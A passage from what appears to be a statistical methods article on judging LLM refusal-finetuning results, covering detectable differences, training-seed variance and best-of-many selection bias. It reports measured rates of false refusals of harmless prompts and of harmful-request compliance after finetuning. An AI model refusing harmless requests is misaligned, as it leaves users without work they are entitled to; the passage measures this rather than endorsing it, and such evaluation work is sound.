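Given the category rates and inferred category sizes, the thresholds added about 22 correct refusals, but only about 15 were in the two targeted categories. The other seven were a net gain across the remaining three. The adjusted tokens may also have caused refusals there, since the categories overlap, or the extra refusals may be noise between runs. Without those seven, F1 would have risen to about 0.943.

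The usual remedy is to split the prompts at random into two halves with the same mix of categories, choose the thresholds on one half, and compute the F1 scores with and without them on the other. Testing on half as many prompts raises the standard error of the thresholded score from 0.0050 to about 0.0071. To use all the data, one can then swap the halves, choose thresholds again, and pool the counts from the two test halves, so that every prompt is tested with thresholds chosen without it.

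Jain and colleagues could also have kept the whole evaluation set for testing if they had chosen the thresholds on training examples set aside before finetuning. CoCoNot has about 10,000 refusal examples and 1,000 contrast examples for training.

### The smallest detectable difference

Before running a comparison, a researcher can calculate how large a true difference must be for the test to detect it reliably. Miller gives a formula for a paired comparison of average scores. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, it is

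smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × √((ω² + w(A)/K(A) + w(B)/K(B)) / n)

The factor 2.80 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. K is the number of responses per prompt, and w is each model's within-prompt variance. The term ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' expected scores. It is small if the same prompts are difficult for both models.

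The generation noise, w, is about 0.033 for the model with the token and 0.048 for the model without it, which adds up to 0.081. Wang's rule of thumb estimates the total paired variance for one response per prompt as the average of the two models' own variances, which is about 0.091. Subtracting the generation noise leaves 0.010 for ω². With 1,379 prompts and one response each, the smallest detectable difference in the share of correct responses is 2.80 × √(0.091/1,379), or 2.3 points. Five responses per prompt reduce the total variance to 0.010 + 0.081/5 = 0.0262, and the smallest detectable difference to 2.80 × √(0.0262/1,379), or 1.2 points.

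For F1, one can multiply the standard error of the gap by 2.80 in the same way:

| Comparison on 1,379 prompts | Share correct, one response | Share correct, five responses | F1, one response | F1, five responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired | 3.2 points | 2.6 points | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| Paired, using Wang's rule of thumb | 2.3 points | 1.2 points | 0.016 | 0.008 |

A paired test with one response per prompt would usually detect a true F1 difference of 0.022 but would often miss one of 0.011. Five responses per prompt would be enough to detect a difference of 0.011. A difference of 0.005 would be too small for either design, and detecting it would take about 14,000 prompts with one response each, or about 3,500 with five.

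The figures for five responses depend heavily on ω², which nobody has measured for these models. An ω² of 0.010 implies a correlation of about 0.9 between the two models' expected scores. If the correlation were 0.5, the smallest detectable F1 difference with five responses would be about 0.014 instead of 0.008. A pilot with two or more responses per prompt from both models would provide an estimate of ω².

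Power calculators can also give a sample size that is too small. Kotawala warns against accounting for pairing by multiplying the per-group sample size from an unpaired comparison by 1 − ρ. With true rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 prompts with three common formulas or programs, about half of the 1,028 needed.

Related prompts further increase the number of prompts needed, particularly if the gap between two models is concentrated in a few topics. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that detecting a 6.6-point gap between two models seemed to require only 432 questions. Grouping the questions by subject raised the number to 13,621, more than the test contains. Refusal recipes often target particular categories, so a comparison on CoCoNot could have the same problem if it is meant to apply to kinds of request not in the benchmark.

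## Comparing finetuning recipes when training itself varies

The scores of 0.918 and 0.940 each come from a single checkpoint. If Jain and colleagues retrained both models with a new random seed, they would get somewhat different scores. The training seed sets, among other things, the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. (The seeds that Larsen varied instead control how a finished model picks its words.) A claim that the refusal token helps is about the average score of all the models each recipe could produce.

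Suppose a researcher trains S models with one recipe and tests them all on the same n prompts, with K responses per prompt and J gradings per response. The earlier variance formula then gains a term:

variance of the recipe's average score = T/S + P/n + R/(SnK) + G/(SnKJ)

T is the variance in expected score across models trained with different seeds. Training more models is the only way to reduce the T term. It also reduces the response and grading terms, but not the prompt term, because every model gets the same prompts.

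Repeated generation from one checkpoint cannot be used to estimate or reduce T, because every run shares the same effect of the training seed. Suppose the training-seed standard deviation of F1 is 0.01 and a single run has a generation noise of 0.0035, as estimated for the model with the refusal token. Five runs of one checkpoint would then show a spread of about 0.0035, but their mean would have a standard error of 0.0101 as an estimate of the recipe's average on these prompts, barely below the 0.0106 from a single run. One run from each of five models trained with different seeds would reduce the standard error to 0.0047 with the same number of responses.

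### How much scores vary between training seeds

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured both kinds of variation. They finetuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. They trained every combination with five seeds for five epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a checkpoint after each epoch, which gave 100 checkpoints. The study has 150 in total, and the other 50 appear to come from finetuning the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

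Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. They generated responses at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and a judge at temperature 0 decided whether each response fulfilled the request. Their "harmfulness score" is the share of requests fulfilled, so it is a compliance rate and not an F1 score. The benchmark has no contrast prompts.

Their repeatability experiment measured generation noise by running the benchmark five times on each checkpoint at a temperature of 0.7. The scores of finetuned models generally varied more than those of the base models. Their reproducibility experiment compared the five models that differed only in training seed. They attribute all the variation at temperature zero to training, which is nearly right because greedy decoding leaves only a little generation noise. At 0.7, each score contains both training-seed noise and generation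 noise.

Llama finetuned on Dolly for four epochs varied the most, scoring from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Five values from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of 0.039. But Fraser and colleagues picked it out as the largest of 20 ranges at that temperature, one for each combination of base model, dataset and epoch. If all 20 combinations were equally noisy and independent, the largest range would typically be about four standard deviations, which would make the standard deviation 0.022. Generation noise could account for about 0.011 of this (if w is 0.05), which leaves roughly 0.02 for the training seed. Checkpoints from successive epochs of one run aren't independent, so the true value may be a little higher.

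The study's main conclusion holds despite this noise, because finetuning raised the harmfulness score well above the base model's in every combination of open model and dataset. The smaller effect of temperature is less certain. The Llama models were more compliant on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one trained model could have found the opposite.

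Other studies have found less variation. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared three recipes for reducing false refusals on three base models, with five seeds each. On five sets of harmless prompts, the share answered had a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.010 across seeds. One set was CoCoNot's contrast prompts, apparently the same 379 that Jain and colleagues used, since each single-model rate corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 379. Pooling the nine standard deviations for that set gives 0.007, or fewer than three prompts. These figures may be low. Chen and colleagues describe the data order as matched, and if it was the same for all five seeds, changing the seed varied less of the training than it would in an ordinary retraining.

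*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and repeated three recipes with a second seed. After 12 epochs, the refusal rate on harmful political prompts had a standard deviation of 0.029 for one recipe and 0.002 for another. A standard deviation from two values is almost useless on its own, because its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. Pooling the three recipes gives a standard deviation of 0.018 for political refusals and 0.013 for false refusals on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest. Across all epochs, the largest gap between the two seeds was 0.041 for political refusals and 0.080 for false refusals. The paper sensibly warns against treating small differences as stable effects.

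| Study | Seeds per recipe | Measure | Standard deviation between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraser and colleagues | 5 | Unsafe requests fulfilled | about 0.02 (inferred) |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 | CoCoNot contrast prompts answered | 0.007 (pooled) |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | 2 | Harmful political prompts refused | 0.018 (pooled) |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | 2 | Safe XSTest prompts refused | 0.013 (pooled) |

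The slopes of F1 give a rough estimate of how much it would vary between seeds in the running case. If both refusal rates varied independently by 0.007 between seeds, F1 would vary by 0.004. With the two values from López-Ávila and colleagues, it would vary by 0.010. The recipes, base models and training methods all differ from those in *Refusal Tokens*, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

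Models with similar total scores can also behave differently on individual prompts. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found that both overall scores and individual predictions varied significantly between seeds on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. The base model adds further variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 32% of the variance in average non-refusal among 150 small models to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of later training.

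Some effects are so large that seed noise hardly matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, finetuned models on three tasks in succession while mixing in examples of refusals and harmless answers. On Mistral-7B, this cut compliance with harmful requests to an average of 51 percentage points below the original model's and raised false refusals on a set of hard prompts by 53 points. They repeated only one task order with three seeds, which is enough for effects of that size. Task order also affected the results, and a single run can't average over that either.

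### The refusal token on three base models

Jain and colleagues report only one trained model for each combination of recipe and base model, so we can't use their data to directly estimate how much results vary with the training seed. They tested the refusal token on three base models, and for one of these they also tested it without contrast examples in the training data. The changes in correct refusals below are calculated from the published category rates, weighted by the inferred category sizes.

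| Base model | Gain in F1 | Change in correct refusals (points) | Change in false refusals (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 | +0.022 | +2.5 | −4.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | +0.024 | +1.8 | −7.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 | +0.003 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3, no contrast examples | +0.014 | +3.1 | +1.1 |

One way to test the recipe is to treat the three base models as replicates, with one gain from each. The three gains have a mean of 0.016 and a standard deviation of 0.0116, so the standard error of the mean is 0.0116/√3 = 0.0067 and t = 2.4. With only two degrees of freedom, t must exceed 4.30 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.13, and the 95% interval for the mean gain runs from −0.012 to 0.045.

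This test doesn't require a separate estimate of training-seed noise, because that noise already contributes to the spread of the three gains, along with generation noise and any real difference in how much the token helps each base model. However, the resulting interval is very wide. The test also assumes that the three base models are independent draws from a population of similar models, which is generous because Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are closely related.

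One can also assume a value for the training-seed noise and check whether the gain would still be significant. For the Llama-3 gap alone, the z of 4.0 for single runs on the same prompts falls to 1.4 if the training-seed standard deviation is 0.01. The gap is significant only if that standard deviation is below about 0.007. Averaging the gains from the three base models raises the limit to 0.009, and including the comparison without contrast examples raises it to about 0.011. Most of the plausible range from other studies is below 0.011, so the four gains together are fairly good evidence that the token raised the average F1 on these prompts for these base models. They are weaker evidence about other base models, because this calculation leaves out how much the gain varies from one base model to another.

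The size of the gain is much less certain. Jain and colleagues suspect that benefits depend on the model and training settings. A developer who adds the token to a new base model could reasonably expect a small improvement, but not necessarily one of 0.022.

With the token, correct refusals rose in all four comparisons, while false refusals fell in two and rose in two. For correct refusals on the three base models, t is 5.7 (p = 0.03). This pattern appeared only after F1 was split into its parts, so it needs a test on newly trained models. Results for single categories are less consistent. With the token, refusals of questions with no settled answer rose from 80.4% to 85.8% on Llama-3 but fell from 86.4% to 79.4% on Llama-3.1.

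When an effect is large and consistent, two base models can be enough to detect it. López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful political ones, with answers that a judge had confirmed were not refusals. False refusals on similar held-out prompts fell by 48 points on Qwen3-8B and by 53 points on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Treating the two models as replicates gives a t of 20 on one degree of freedom, well above the 12.7 required for significance at the 5% level (two-sided).

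### How many seeds a comparison needs

For two recipes with the same number of independently trained models, the number of seeds per recipe for 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

S = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/gap)² = 15.7 × (σ/gap)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores across separately trained models, including the generation noise from each model's evaluation runs. The formula gives 4 seeds per recipe for detecting a gap of 0.02 if σ is 0.01, and 16 if σ is 0.02.

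The formula treats σ as known. In practice the researcher has to estimate it from the same few models and use a t-test, which takes more seeds:

| σ | Seeds per recipe for a gap of 0.02 | Seeds per recipe for a gap of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 17 |
| 0.02 | 17 | 64 |

If σ is 0.01, detecting the 0.005 gap between using one refusal token and using one per category would take 64 seeds per recipe. Few research groups would train the 128 models this requires, and for most it wouldn't be worthwhile.

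Five seeds can be enough to detect a difference of 2 points when results vary little between seeds. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered an average of 90.3% of CoCoNot's contrast prompts when trained with Chen and colleagues' new method, compared with 88.3% after plain finetuning. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.9 and 0.5 points, respectively. The gap of 2.0 points has a standard error of 0.46 points (t = 4.2), so it is clearly significant for these prompts.

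They also used the same five seeds for every recipe, which allows a comparison seed by seed. This helps only if seeds that produce high scores with one recipe tend to do so with the other. Pairing by seed also raises the threshold for significance, from 2.31 for an unpaired t-test with eight degrees of freedom to 2.78 for a paired one with four. It therefore makes a difference easier to detect only if it reduces the standard error by at least 17%, which takes a correlation of about 0.3 between the two recipes' scores. Researchers should choose between the two tests before looking at the results. Pairing by prompt remains useful whichever test they choose.

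Chen and colleagues tested significance with a hierarchical bootstrap. They drew five seeds with replacement, resampled the prompts within each selected seed, and computed the difference between two recipes, repeating this 10,000 times. If they drew prompts separately for each seed, the bootstrap treated the five models as though they had answered different sets of questions, which makes prompt noise look up to √5 times too small. For a claim about new prompts, each repetition should use the same draw of prompts for all the seeds. Resampling only five seeds also understates their variance by a fifth, for the same reason that resampling five responses does.

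### Picking the best of many recipes or epochs

Researchers often try many recipes and report the best one. If ten recipes have the same true average and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score will on average be 0.015 above that average. With five recipes the gap is 0.012, and with 20 it is 0.019, almost as large as the refusal token's gain on Llama-3. Comparing the best recipe with a baseline that had only one try would make a change with no effect look like an improvement.

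The same thing happens with random seeds. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that the best of many finetuning runs, which differed only in their seeds, scored substantially higher on validation data than the expected score of a single run. The effect was strongest on small datasets. The models were variants of BERT, an older type of language model, but the same statistics apply to any noisy score.

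How to correct for this depends on whether the researcher wants to evaluate the checkpoint or the recipe. Adding generation noise of 0.0035 to the example with ten recipes raises the winner's expected excess to 0.0163. Testing the winning checkpoint again on the same prompts lowers the excess only to 0.0145, because the retest removes the luck in the original responses but not the luck in training. Most of the remaining excess is a real advantage for a developer who plans to release that checkpoint, though some of it may be specific to the benchmark's prompts. But all of it is error in an estimate of the recipe's performance, so a researcher who wants to recommend the recipe has to train it again with new seeds and leave the original score out of the average.

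Choosing among epochs of one training run usually inflates the score less than choosing among separate runs, because successive checkpoints share much of their noise. If 12 epochs had equal true scores and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.8, picking the best would add about 0.007. If each recipe is scored at its best epoch, a recipe with more saved checkpoints also has an advantage.

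The simplest solution is to fix the epoch in advance. López-Ávila and colleagues, who saved a checkpoint after each of 12 epochs, compare recipes at matched epochs. Another option is to choose the epoch by a measure other than the refusal score. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue for setting training options by accuracy on the task that the finetuning is meant to teach. In their experiments, accuracy was generally highest after the last of five epochs, while harmful responses generally increased in the first two epochs and decreased later. A researcher who stopped after one epoch could therefore reach a different conclusion about safety from one who trained for five.

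### Dividing a fixed budget

The table shows why it is a poor use of money to train one model and test it thoroughly, even though training is usually the expensive part. In this example, training a model costs 20 times as much as one benchmark run, the budget for each recipe is enough for 120 benchmark runs, and the training-seed and generation noise are 0.01 and 0.0035, as before.

| Models trained per recipe | Benchmark runs per model | Standard error of the recipe's F1, same prompts |
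| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.0071 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0045 |

The best number of runs per model follows from the same rule that Zhou, Wen and colleagues derived for prompts and responses:

runs per model = (generation noise / training-seed noise) × √(cost of training / cost of a run)

With these numbers, the optimal number of runs per model is 0.35 × √20, or about 1.6. A second run is worthwhile only if training costs at least 16 times as much as a run, and five runs would be optimal at a ratio of about 200. If the training-seed noise were only 0.004, that last ratio would fall to about 33. A pilot with two or three seeds and two runs of each model would give a first estimate of both kinds of noise, though the estimate for seeds would be very rough.

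Finetuning can be cheap enough to repeat with several seeds. Chen and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat by the standard method in 9.5 minutes on one graphics processor. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to finetune GPT-4o-mini once on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, and they repeated only the Alpaca version with several seeds because of the cost. With larger models, researchers may not be able to afford even a second training run. They can still report a difference between two checkpoints, as long as they limit the conclusion to those checkpoints.

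Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five different models against five runs of one model. Which is better depends on the claim. All the runs should use the same base model if the claim is about that model, but it is better to spread them across base models if the claim is about base models in general, because each additional one helps average out both training luck and real differences between base models. Training each of several base models with two seeds is a reasonable compromise, since comparing the seeds shows how much of the variation is luck.

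One grading per response is still enough, and leftover money is better spent on hand labels. These should cover several trained models from each recipe, because extra seeds don't remove a judge bias that favors one recipe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues discovered a judge failure by reading some of the responses. After finetuning on multiple-choice questions, a small Qwen model had replied to many safety prompts with a single character, and the judge had labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.
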